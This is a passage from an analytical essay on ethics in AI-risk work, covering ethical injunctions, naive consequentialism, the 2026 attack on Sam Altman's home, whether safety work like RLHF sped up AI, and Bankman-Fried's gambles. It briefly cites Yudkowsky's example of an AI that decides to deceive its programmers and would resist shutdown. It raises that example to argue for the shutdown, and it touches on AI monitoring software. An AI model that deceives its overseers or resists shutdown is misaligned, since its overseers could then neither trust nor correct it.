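| 10% | 8% | 50% |
| 30% | 3% | 25% |

If Yudkowsky's evolutionary claim is true, people are in the bottom row whenever breaking the rule would bring them power or money. But when only 1% of cases are justified, even an unusually careful reasoner, in the top row, is wrong slightly more than half the times they conclude that breaking a rule is justified.

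Nobody has measured these rates for moral decisions, so the table can't settle a particular case. But it does show that someone who says the threat of extinction makes AI an exception is claiming that cases where breaking a rule is justified are much more common in AI work than elsewhere. She needs evidence for that besides the argument that persuaded her, or she will be counting the same argument twice.

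### Rules to keep even when breaking them seems right

Yudkowsky calls a rule of this kind an ethical injunction. In *Ethical Injunctions*, also from 2008, he defines it as a rule against doing something even when your brain has calculated that it is the right thing to do. One of his examples is never to murder an innocent person who has helped you, because you are far more likely to have made a mistake than to have found a case where the murder is right.

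He gives two grounds for injunctions. The first is corrupted hardware. The second is that some kinds of act occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons the person never considered. We can learn from history which kinds these are, even when our calculation looks sound. He calls such acts black swan bets, and he thinks self-deception is the worst of them. A person who takes comfort in a false belief about her health may be happier for years, then find a lump and pray instead of seeing a doctor. While she holds the belief, she can't estimate how much it might harm her, because she would need to know the truth.

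One objection is that a person who knows about both problems can include them in her calculation and rob the bank if the answer still favours it. A defender of expected value could correct for the optimizer's curse in the same way, and she would have a point if she had a record of past errors. Yudkowsky answers that the same brain does both calculations. He compares the person to a half-finished AI that concludes it ought to deceive its programmers. They would want it to shut down at once, without checking whether shutting down was for the best, because the fault that led it to favour deception would probably lead it to reject the shutdown too.

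He also noticed that people who think they have outgrown their ethics, including those who urged him to lie about AI to win support, nearly always propose to relax them. He says his own rules had become stricter than the ones his parents taught him. This is only his impression, but it suggests a check anyone can apply. Someone who revises her rules honestly should sometimes find that she has been too lenient. If every revision permits something she already wanted to do, she is probably changing the rules to suit her wishes.

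He advises against revising moral rules in the moment of temptation, but he doesn't claim that people should never revise them. He says that the question of whether someone is still "dumber than [her] ethics" has no automatic answer.

### Do higher stakes change the answer?

One reader in 2008 asked what happens when killing one person would save not five people but 500, or a number too large to write out. On the invented figures above, this is a serious problem for the argument. If one apparent exception in twelve is real, and the mistaken ones kill one person and save nobody, then killing one person to save five saves an average of 5/12 of a life for each person killed. Killing one to save twelve saves as many lives as it takes, on average, and killing one to save 500 saves about 42.

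The argument can survive higher stakes in two ways. The chance of being right may fall as the claimed benefit rises, because anyone can justify almost anything by claiming that enough depends on it. For 500 lives it would have to fall below one in 500, and nobody can show that it does. The other way is for the harm done by mistakes to grow along with the benefit, and for extinction there is better reason to expect that. Suppose a drastic act would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point if the reasoner is right, as she is one time in twelve, and would raise it by $x$ points if she is wrong. It does net harm whenever

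$$\tfrac{11}{12}\,x>\tfrac{1}{12}\times 1,\qquad\text{that is, } x>\tfrac{1}{11}\approx 0.09\text{ points}$$

The badness of extinction cancels out of the result because it multiplies both sides equally. A person who insists that humanity's survival justifies any action makes her possible mistakes worse by the same factor as she makes her possible success better.

This protection fails when a mistake would do only ordinary harm. If a theft could help prevent extinction and could not make it more likely, the calculation would favour the theft at almost any odds. To rule out making extinction more likely, the thief would have to be sure that nobody would discover the theft and trust her colleagues less as a result, and that no one would imitate her for a worse cause. People can rarely be sure of this, which is much of the case for the injunction.

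Yudkowsky himself doubts that any injunction should bind in every situation. He describes a wartime operation in which Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. A watchman who found them aboard agreed to keep quiet, but they decided not to warn him. Eighteen people died. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, but he can't bring himself to condemn the saboteurs. So he states a rule against killing innocent people who have helped you and almost immediately gives a case where he won't apply it. This is honest, but it means that anyone contemplating something drastic can always compare herself to the saboteurs.

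### Why trust the rules, then?

If human brains are corrupted, the people who made the rules had corrupted brains too. Another reader in 2008 found it suspicious that the limits Yudkowsky set himself, supposedly to correct for his own bias, matched what law and custom already required. Those rules developed for many other reasons, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were exactly the ones that correct for self-serving reasoning.

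The moral rules Yudkowsky recommends don't exactly match those of law and custom. No law forbids self-deception, for example, which he thinks people should hardly ever allow themselves. A commenter suggested that societies may favour simple prohibitions because it is easy to check whether someone has kept them, and Yudkowsky agreed that he should have thought of this. The ease of checking explains why custom forbids theft much more clearly than, say, starting a project without looking for its risks, although the second may do more harm.

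The best reason to trust an old rule over a new argument is that the people who made the rule weren't facing the reasoner's temptation. Thieves, victims and bystanders with conflicting interests all shaped the law against theft, while the argument for a particular theft comes from the person who wants to commit it. Yudkowsky adds that clever people worked out the ethics of the Enlightenment by arguing about the lessons of history, though he thinks the authority of the past has limits.

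None of this will correct a mistake that everyone shares, and neither will a vote. People in many societies have thought it right to torture heretics, and the law once required Americans to return escaped slaves. Distrust of one's own reasoning most strongly supports rules that forbid harming others. It gives much less support to rules that require harm, because those rules also rest on arguments, though older ones, for harming people for the greater good.

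Another commenter in 2008 suggested that humility about one's own reasoning might itself be an excuse. People might keep the rules because they can't bear the thought that they ought to kill 10,000 people for a 10% chance of saving a million, which would save 100,000 on average. If Yudkowsky is right about the limits of introspection, no one can use it to rule this out. But wrongly agreeing means killing 10,000 people, while wrongly refusing leaves the million in the danger they were already in, and others can still try to help them.

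### The bank-robbery test

In 2022, Yudkowsky suggested that some people can reason from consequences more safely than others, and illustrated the difference with the question of why someone shouldn't rob a bank and give the money to the poor. The safer kind of person thinks unprompted of the cost of insuring banks, the chance of getting caught, the damage to her reputation, and what happens to a society where people can't trust one another or where everyone with a good cause robs banks. To her, these are all consequences, so consequentialism obviously rules out the robbery.

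Another kind of person may well say "What if everyone did that?" when asked whether the robbery is a good idea. But when asked about its *consequences*, he mentions only the money reaching the poor. He seems to believe that "consequences" means only direct and obvious effects, and that a consequentialist has to do anything that has a good effect. If someone points out the loss of trust, he takes it as an objection to consequentialism, when it is a consequence he left out.

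Yudkowsky thinks the second kind of person should ask himself what is good or bad behaviour instead of trying to be a consequentialist. His informal judgement already accounts for lost trust and for other people copying him, but he leaves these out when he switches to formal calculation. He then makes grand plans that others can see will fail. This mistake is usually called naive consequentialism, which means acting on a direct calculation that ignores indirect effects and one's own unreliability.

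The example explains well how an intelligent person can talk himself into something he would find stupid in ordinary conversation, but it works less well as a way of sorting people. Yudkowsky offers no evidence that people fall into two stable kinds, and the same person may see the indirect effects of a robbery but miss those of a research grant. Everyone has heard why robbing banks is wrong, so someone who answers well may only be remembering the reasons. Yudkowsky anticipates this objection and says that the first kind of person would also find the reasons in an unfamiliar case. The funder who first assessed Grant A might have passed the bank-robbery test easily, but she still needed a colleague to tell her that the research could speed up dangerous systems.

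It is also hard to reconcile with his argument of 2008. If all humans find good reasons for self-serving acts, people who easily think of indirect effects will be good at finding indirect *benefits* too. They may also be the most confident that they can be trusted to calculate. The test can detect whether someone leaves out indirect effects, which is the first half of the definition of naive consequentialism, but not whether they overlook their own unreliability, which is the second half.

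### Hidden risks in projects that break no rules

Most decisions in AI risk work don't involve anything like robbery. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, describes in *Managing risks while trying to do good* how self-interest can distort decisions that no moral rule forbids. He argues that almost everyone wants status, and that people award it to altruists for trying to do good, long before anyone knows the results. People can hardly avoid doing this, because altruists need encouragement, as well as some influence to get anything done.

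An altruist who cares about status will try to appear to do good as well as to do it. The two aims usually favour the same actions, but they conflict over risk. Suppose the funder of Grant A has won praise for it and then learns that it might backfire. Disclosing the risk would mean admitting that the grant is worth less than people thought and may do more harm than good, whereas she can keep the praise by playing the risk down, perhaps even to herself. A rule against lying won't stop her, since she may never say anything she believes to be false.

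Dai recommends that altruists make a habit of asking themselves and one another which risks they may be ignoring. Organisations could appoint risk managers. Outsiders could withhold praise from a group that keeps no list of its main risks or avoids questions about them. He recognises that because outsiders know less than the group, the group could put on a show of managing risk, like pointless airport security.

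One reply is that he has the direction of the bias wrong for AI safety and for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Since the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had close ties to that movement, people there have gained respect and funding by worrying about what could go wrong. On this view, those who care most about status are too cautious, because they want to avoid anything that might make them look bad.

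Both accounts can be true of the same person. Praise and blame depend on what other people can see, so someone who cares about them will be too careful about visible risks and too careless about hidden ones. She might refuse to fund a controversial researcher because the researcher's next scandal would be blamed on her, but approve a project that slightly speeds up every AI company because nobody could trace the speedup to her.

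In a second reply, a reader warns of a heckler's veto. If anyone can stop a project by naming a risk, advice to avoid risky things soon becomes advice to do nothing. Dai's proposals don't require a veto, though, because a risk officer can make sure the funder hears about a danger and still leave the decision to her. The same reader suggests hiring someone with a good record in prediction markets, where people bet on future events, so that others could trust the officer's sense of proportion. That would help with risks like the ones people bet on, but much less with the chance that a research grant backfires.

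### An attack in the name of extinction risk

On 10 April 2026, someone attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas, who allegedly also threatened OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour after the attack. Nobody was injured, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). In May he pleaded not guilty in a state court to attempted murder and attempted arson, and he also faces federal charges. According to court filings cited in AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026), he had written that AI was a danger to humanity and warned of "impending extinction". His lawyer blamed a mental health crisis, and the judge agreed to an evaluation. If the lawyer is right, an argument about ethics probably would not have stopped him.

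Gunfire at Sam Altman's home followed within three days of the first attack there. Fortune's *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the authorities attributed the first attack to hatred of AI, but it gives no such motive for the second. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found no clear trend of AI-related violence up to that point.

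The groups that campaign against AI development condemned the attack. PauseAI and Stop AI both said the suspect had never been a member (Goldman, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). PauseAI disclosed in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None called explicitly for violence, but moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, called the attack "utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). MIRI's Nate Soares also condemned the violence, according to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter.

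The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported that some people in Silicon Valley accused AI's critics of inspiring the attack. According to The AI Daily Brief, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch made the more limited criticism that activism by non-experts now adds little, because experts are already discussing the risks, and that it may lead to violence. PauseAI argues that violence is more likely without a peaceful movement, because frightened people will look for something to do and will act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. One suspect spent two years on the edge of such a movement, but a single case can't show whether Critch or PauseAI is right.

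In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published three days after the attack, Yudkowsky argues that unlawful violence could not prevent extinction even if someone were willing to commit it. AI companies can replace any executive or researcher. If one company closed, others would buy the chips it had planned to use, and a superhuman AI built in another country would be just as deadly. A ban has to work everywhere, so it needs an international treaty. Violence makes a treaty less likely because the movement loses the sympathy of politicians and the public. He compares a desperate person who turns to violence with a parent who kills puppies to cure a child's cancer, which wouldn't work however sure the parent was of the diagnosis.

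The treaty he wants would itself depend on force. If a country defied it and diplomacy failed, he would want the other signatories to destroy its data centre with conventional weapons, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. He thinks this differs greatly from a private attack, because lawful force comes from a known source under published rules, and anyone can avoid it by obeying them. Many governments with conflicting interests would also have to agree to the treaty, which protects against one person's self-serving reasoning. It offers less protection against a mistake the governments share. The airstrike would also still be a harmful act done for the greater good, so its supporters have reason to look for errors in their own reasoning too.

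The puppy comparison uses reasoning that a consequentialist accepts, but she still has to judge whether violence works. The 2008 injunction is less demanding because she can follow it without making that judgment. Zvi Mowshowitz avoids the question differently in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, where he holds that violence would be immoral even if it worked.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a reason for a view like that. He argues that much of ordinary morality is about respecting the boundaries that let people with different values live together, such as those around their bodies, homes and property. The fact that someone doesn't want to be killed is a reason not to kill him, apart from any risk that the killer has miscalculated. Carlsmith's reason would apply even to an AI that never miscalculated, whereas Yudkowsky allows that such an AI might rightly push one person in front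 of the train.

Carlsmith accepts that people may cross a boundary to stop a worse violation, such as genocide, and may kill in self-defence where it is necessary and proportionate. Someone who believes that AI companies are about to kill everyone could claim such an exception. They would have to judge for themselves that the threat was real, that violence would stop it and that nothing else would. Yudkowsky's 2008 argument gives them reason to distrust all three judgements.

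## Has work meant to reduce AI risk made it worse?

Some people who try to reduce AI risk by doing research, advising governments, starting organisations or warning the public suspect that this work has added to the danger. Elias Schmied couldn't find a good list of the ways it might do so, so he wrote one in June 2026. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* opens with a remark by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic. An interviewer, Rob Wiblin, had asked him whether someone with a well-defined safety project could be 60% confident of doing good, or whether the balance of good over harm was closer to 51 to 49. Karnofsky tended to think it was worse than 51 to 49.

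In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky put the odds of helping rather than harming at 51 to 49 for one person who picks one project and hopes to improve the next several billion years. He found 60 to 40 more reasonable for more modest aims. He also thought that doing far more of every kind of safety work at once would probably have better odds than 51 to 49.

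A simple model shows how both can be true. Suppose each project has a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49% chance of doing one unit of harm, independently of the others. With 1,000 such projects, there is a 73% chance that the good ones outnumber the harmful ones, and with 10,000 the chance is 98%. This depends on the projects failing for different reasons. If most of them also help companies build powerful AI sooner, and the harm from that outweighs the good they do, then those projects are all harmful and adding more of them makes things worse.

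### How safety work could backfire

Schmied's eight entries overlap. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Quotes*, a collection of similar admissions by people in the field, adds some detail. Together, the two sources describe six kinds of harm.

| Harm | How it would happen | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Faster AI | Safety research makes products more useful, and warnings attract money and talent | Real cases, but people dispute the size of the effect |
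| False reassurance | Companies or governments trust a safety method that doesn't work | Plausible, but hard to trace to a particular decision |
| Power in the wrong hands | Better control over AI helps a small group seize power, or regulation leaves AI with a few companies | A long history of concentrated power going badly, mostly without AI |
| Hostile reactions | Activists or researchers antagonise people whose help they need | Anecdotes |
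| Lower standards | The field grows and its members become less honest or careful | Impressions of people in the field |
| Harm to AI systems | AI systems turn out to have interests that safety measures violate, or come to resent their controllers | Depends on unsettled questions about AI minds |

Wei Dai argues, in a passage DiGiovanni quotes, that even successful safety research can speed up AI. Some safety problems are "legible", meaning that company leaders and politicians can see them and are unlikely to allow a system's release until they are solved. Others are obscure, and a system may be released with those unsolved. Solving a legible problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to work on the obscure ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value for human survival. His argument assumes that leaders would otherwise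 have delayed the release. If they would have released the system anyway, solving the problem makes the release safer without bringing it forward.

Concentrated power is harder to avoid because many remedies for other dangers make it worse. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, points out that a handful of AI companies would be easier to coordinate and regulate than a large number, but those few would control an extremely powerful technology. Wiblin adds that similarly well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. Suppose a law that allowed only two AI companies would cut that chance by a tenth but add one percentage point to the chance of a dictatorship. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 50% would expect the law to lower it by five points, while someone who puts it at 0.1% would expect a reduction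 of only 0.01 points and think the law a terrible idea.

Technical researchers can't avoid this by staying out of politics. Karnofsky expects their results to influence policy because politicians will look at how solvable the problems seem. A commenter on Schmied's list worries that software for monitoring and controlling AI could share a weakness of security software, which often has privileged access to the systems it protects. A flaw in such software gives attackers a new way in.

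### Founding OpenAI and Anthropic

Schmied's most infamous example of safety work speeding up AI is that people concerned about safety helped, to varying extents, to create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit meant to develop AI for everyone's benefit. In 2020 some of its staff decided it was putting speed ahead of safety and left to found Anthropic. Both companies now compete to build the world's most powerful models.

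A reader commenting on *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* compares this with virology. Few effective altruists start companies to do dangerous virus experiments more responsibly than the competition, though the same argument would support doing so. The reader suspects that people in AI safety defend the companies partly because they profit from them.

Karnofsky argues in defence that a company with leading models can do things that outsiders can't, such as developing safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy and reporting what the strongest models can do. He also says that many of the people involved don't believe in the risks and would be delighted to see Anthropic drop out, so he rejects the idea that the companies would all prefer to slow down and race only because the others do. If everyone who shares his fears left the AI companies, he expects that progress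 would slow slightly and less worried people would take over the investment and much of the talent. He would like AI to advance more slowly, but thinks this would be a bad trade. Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic because his wife is its president and a co-founder.

His estimate is about 2025, so it can't show whether founding the companies was a mistake. By then many companies were racing, partly because OpenAI had shown how popular a chatbot could be. The other companies' refusal to stop in 2025 doesn't justify having helped start the race ten years earlier.

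Without OpenAI, Google would still have had the researchers, the computers and the basic design behind today's language models. But Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, has noted that Google at first decided not to scale up its language models aggressively. This suggests that OpenAI made the race start earlier. The case against Anthropic is weaker. Its founders already knew how to build large models and could have kept doing so at OpenAI or elsewhere, so the new company mainly added a competitor and more investment.

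One way to estimate such effects is to look at how long rivals took to match each advance. If a rival needed only three months, the leader probably didn't speed progress up by years. But rivals could study the leader's results, and often invested because of them, so they would have taken longer on their own. The gap therefore understates the leader's influence by an unknown amount.

### Training from human feedback

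Christiano's own research is the best-documented case. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the sort of answer they prefer. Christiano worked on the method from 2017 to 2020 as a step towards AI that does what people want. OpenAI then used it to train ChatGPT. Two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), but denied that progress on RLHF automatically counts as progress on alignment.

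A critic replied in the comments that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, an older model that had attracted far less attention. He credited ChatGPT with starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and guessed that its effect equalled about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano thought this estimate was far too high. He said that if people credited every important product, company and decision with effects that large, the total would be many times the variation in investment to be explained.

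He later withdrew part of that objection. Independent influences don't add up in the ordinary way, because some push investment up while others push it down. If 100 of them each move it by $10 billion, their combined standard deviation in billions of dollars is

$$\sqrt{100\times 10^2}=100$$

and not 1,000. An effect of $10 billion is therefore possible even when there are many others like it, though this doesn't show that ChatGPT had one.

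The two then found that they disagreed less than they had thought. The critic, using a broad definition, put total investment in AI for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano could accept that, and estimated that such an increase would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks and that the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT was probably one to four weeks. The critic's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the new money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI investment, and he saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

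How much RLHF contributed to that effect depends on what OpenAI would have done without it. Christiano thought that training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well. He saw only modest differences between an earlier OpenAI model tuned on examples and one trained with human feedback. The critic replied that RLHF was much better at stopping a chatbot from making controversial statements, and that such statements had been the main obstacle to selling one. A few weeks later Microsoft released its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious for aggressive replies. Another commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If that guess is right, RLHF had solved exactly the kind of legible problem that Dai describes, and Sydney is good evidence for the critic, though it is only one product.

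The other question is whether someone else would have developed RLHF. *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) names DeepMind's Sparrow, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude among the chatbots that made the method famous. All three companies had it early on, but not independently. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and DeepMind researchers had written a well-known paper on the method with Christiano in 2017. The critic wanted to see a team that hadn't drawn on Christiano's work, and none of the three qualifies.

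He also complained that people working on RLHF used to tell him it might well not happen without them. They can't rely on that claim when counting the benefits and then say someone else would have done the work when counting the harms. If another team would have developed the method a year later, Christiano's work brought both its benefits and its harms forward by a year.

Christiano conceded two points. He had expected more advanced alignment methods that build on RLHF to start working on fairly small models, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. Researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that did work on small models. He also thought critics had a better case against safety-minded people helping to train language models at all, a broader charge that applies to much of the early staff of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

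### Public warnings

Sam Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding when few took AGI seriously, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed saying this about one of his harshest critics, but he was there when OpenAI began and could speak about that decision first-hand.

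When Yudkowsky warned about AGI, he argued in detail that it was possible and that whoever built it would decide the future. An investor could accept that argument and ignore the part about extinction. Films such as *The Terminator* offered no such argument, and they showed murderous machines to millions of people without starting a race to build one. His argument would have mattered most before about 2015, when the idea of AGI was unfamiliar and a few rich people could decide whether an AGI company existed. By 2023 investors could try ChatGPT for themselves, and even Christiano's critic blamed a product for the race between Google and Microsoft.

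The evidence that warnings led governments to get involved is weaker. The US Treasury's worry that China wouldn't pause, for example, could have come from the models' commercial and military uses alone. Letters and emails from the early years might show which investors the warnings persuaded, but not whether those people would have invested anyway a few years later, once language models began to work.

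### The disasters that didn't happen

Acceleration leaves evidence, such as products, investments and the names of the people responsible. But if a safety team persuades a company to fix a model that would have caused a disaster, there is no disaster to count. A list of harms is therefore easier to write than a list of benefits, and its length is weak evidence of whether the work has done more harm than good. Schmied puts the chance that AI safety work has been good on balance at about 60%, though he holds this view very lightly. He wrote his list of harms because he thinks people in the field are sometimes overconfident, which can make them too eager to act.

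Declining to do this work also has consequences. If Christiano had worked on something else, someone might have built popular chatbots with a cruder method, and fewer people would have known how to control their behaviour. A researcher who turns down a job at an AI company may leave it to someone who thinks the risks are imaginary.

The estimates in the RLHF debate at least show what we would need to know to judge whether the research increased the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra month of preparation before AGI lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Bringing AGI forward by one week, Christiano's lowest figure, then raises the risk by about 0.02 points, and bringing it forward by 16 weeks raises it by about 0.37. To have lowered the risk overall, RLHF research would have to have reduced it by more than that in other ways, and any estimate of that reduction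 would involve at least as much guesswork. The evidence supports the claim that safety-minded people have made AI arrive somewhat sooner, but not the claim that the world would be safer if they had all stayed out of the field.

### Can a safety measure be worse than none?

In *AI safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) make a case against safety measures that doesn't depend on any of this history. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't stop her from falling, but it will help her climb higher first, so a friend who hands it over turns a few broken bones into a fatal accident. The philosophers think AI safety measures may similarly delay a failure until it does more harm.

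Their argument has four premises:

1. An AI safety failure is certain to occur, where a failure means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we adopt safety measures than if we don't.
4. If we expect an action to make things go worse, we shouldn't take it.

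It follows that we shouldn't adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues don't extend the argument to sterilising surgical instruments or checking aircraft, because those precautions don't obviously make the instruments or aircraft more dangerous over time. They present the argument as a puzzle and consider three kinds of reply.

Optimists reject premise 1 and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if there is no limit to the damage AI could do, safety has to become almost perfect, but every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. Precision is also harder than destruction, as hitting the bullseye is harder than hitting the wall. AI could help design the safeguards, but its power to harm would keep growing along with its power to protect, and a catastrophe could happen if the power to harm were ahead even briefly.

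People who favour mitigation accept that AI will fail and try to limit the damage, which challenges premise 2. Cappelen and colleagues reply that undoing harm is usually harder than preventing it, and that mitigation may also spread failures out in time, so that some come much earlier and others much later. If damage grows faster than AI's power, this spread increases the average damage. Suppose damage equals the square of AI's power. A failure that always happens at a power of 5 does 25 units of damage, but one equally likely to happen at 2 or 8 does (4 + 64)/2 = 34 on average. They concede that measures that both prevent and soften a climber's fall, such as handles fixed to the rock, could be a great idea.

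Holists say it is a mistake to look only at the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town and then a city. Saving the village makes the first explosion bigger, because the town is now the first target, but anyone who can save the village should obviously do it. Cappelen and colleagues treat holism as an attack on premise 3. That seems to be a mistake, because a holist can agree that safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful, but deny premise 2, that this makes the world worse overall.

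Premise 2 carries most of the weight. A climber who falls lands back on the ground, but a company whose AI kills 10,000 people may repair the fault and carry on with a model that is just as powerful. An early failure helps only if it persuades people to stop or to change course. Let $r$ be the probability that a small, early disaster prevents a large one in this way, and let $s$ be the probability that the safety measure prevents the large one. If the small disaster does damage $d$ and the large one $D$, the safety measure makes things worse only when

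$$(1-s)D>d+(1-r)D,\qquad\text{that is, } r>s+\frac{d}{D}$$

If a small disaster kills 10,000 people and a large one kills eight billion, $d/D$ is about one in 800,000 and hardly matters. Whether the safety measure does net good then depends on whether it is more likely than a small disaster to prevent the large one. Premise 1 doesn't have to be strictly true for the argument to work. If the measure has a 5% chance of preventing the large disaster and a small disaster has a 10% chance, the measure still does net harm. If the chances are reversed, it does net good, even though it is still very likely to fail.

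Some holists hope to learn from failure. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the reasoning about one climb applies equally to every later climb, but this is true only if each fall ends at the bottom. They also mention the view that a mild failure would change nothing and only a severe one would end all climbing. They call this view somewhat naive but admit they have no decisive argument against it. There is little evidence about $r$, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel was divided on the question.

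Premise 3 fails for some safety measures. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *AI Safety* objected that the main measure Yudkowsky proposes is to stop building more powerful AI, and a climber who stops doesn't get any higher. Another reader accepted that the argument applied to alignment methods he had proposed. But he noted that companies seem to be rushing ahead without any promising method, in which case they will build equally powerful AI with or without one.

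The argument that safety work has increased risk is most convincing for measures that a company needs before it can sell a more powerful system but that wouldn't work on a much more powerful one. RLHF may be an example. But anyone who concludes that she should withhold a working safeguard, so that 10,000 deaths will frighten others into caution, has all the usual reasons to suspect a mistake, because she is justifying a very harmful act by appeal to the greater good.

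### Bankman-Fried's double-or-nothing bets

In all these cases, people may have misjudged the effects of their actions. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, publicly defended a kind of gamble that leads to ruin even when the gambler estimates every probability correctly.

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. According to the transcript of *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler, Bankman-Fried never gave a plain yes. He said he felt very strongly that a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to social welfare, but he asked whether the two Earths would really be separate and how anyone could know that the odds were real. After Bankman-Fried set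 those doubts aside, Cowen suggested that he would end up gambling everyone out of existence. Bankman-Fried replied, "Not necessarily," since the game might lead instead to "an enormously valuable existence".

Each bet multiplies the expected stake by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten bets the expected stake and the chance of having anything left are

$$1.02^{10}\approx 1.22,\qquad 0.51^{10}\approx 0.0012$$

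After ten bets, the expected stake has grown by 22%, but the chance that anything survives is 0.12%, or about one in 840. All of the expected value comes from the case in which the player wins every bet and has 1,024 Earths. After 100 bets, the expected stake is about seven times its starting value, and the chance of having anything left is less than one in 10²⁹.

A person who takes every bet in Cowen's game will almost certainly lose everything, even though each bet has a positive expected value. The odds are known exactly, so neither the optimizer's curse nor self-serving bias plays any part. The result depends on valuing two Earths twice as highly as one. Someone who counts only survival and extinction would refuse the first bet, because it brings a 49% chance of extinction and a second Earth adds nothing to the chance of survival in the game.

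Caroline Ellison, Bankman-Fried's former colleague and girlfriend, testified that he once told her he would be happy to take an even riskier bet, a coin flip that would destroy the world on tails and make it twice as good on heads (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). With a fair coin, that bet has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 = 1, the same as leaving the world alone, so if she remembered the terms correctly, even maximising expected value gave him no reason to flip.

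Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced Sam Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison in March 2024 (Schwartz, 2024). The defence had said that Bankman-Fried made decisions "with math in his head". Kaplan agreed that he looked at decisions in terms of expected value, but held it against him. In Kaplan's view, Bankman-Fried had run his companies by weighing the risk of getting caught against the chance of large gains. Kaplan didn't accept that the motive was altruistic, and said that Bankman-Fried wanted political influence. Bankman-Fried spent more than $93 million on political donations (Fortune, 2024).

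The principle Sam Bankman-Fried defended in public would have given him no reason to stop doubling his bets, whatever his motive. He was also betting with money that belonged to FTX's customers, who hadn't agreed to the risk. His case doesn't prove that sincere concern for humanity leads to fraud, because an ambitious man could have used the same reasoning as an excuse.

AI safety groups were exposed to the same bets. According to 80,000 Hours, Bankman-Fried had become the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist projects and to projects aimed at the far future. 80,000 Hours had presented him as a model for ambitious careers and withdrew its endorsement after the collapse. His FTX Future Fund started in February 2022, planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year, and shut down in November. The forum entry *Future Fund* gives its total grants as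 around $100 million, while Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund* lists $132 million in the first four months, about $32 million of it for AI safety. All the fund's staff resigned, saying they believed it couldn't honour the grants it had promised.

FTX and its executives had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations, according to New York Times figures cited in *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*. Anthropic received $500 million of this, and the others had about $30 million in total. Some of the others feared that the bankruptcy court would make them return money. Open Philanthropy later gave $753,162 to help individual grantees of the Future Fund move on to other work, a small sum compared with the hundreds of millions a year that the field had begun to expect. But a founder who refused to gamble might never have had hundreds of millions to promise.

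## What is the "death with dignity" rule, and does it improve decisions?

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post for people who thought humanity had almost no chance of surviving AI. People who believe that may stop working because nothing they do seems to matter, or gamble everything on a wild plan because they think they have nothing left to lose. Yudkowsky wanted to prevent both, so he proposed that people stop setting their hearts on survival and try to help humanity "die with slightly more dignity".

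### A pessimistic post on April Fools' Day

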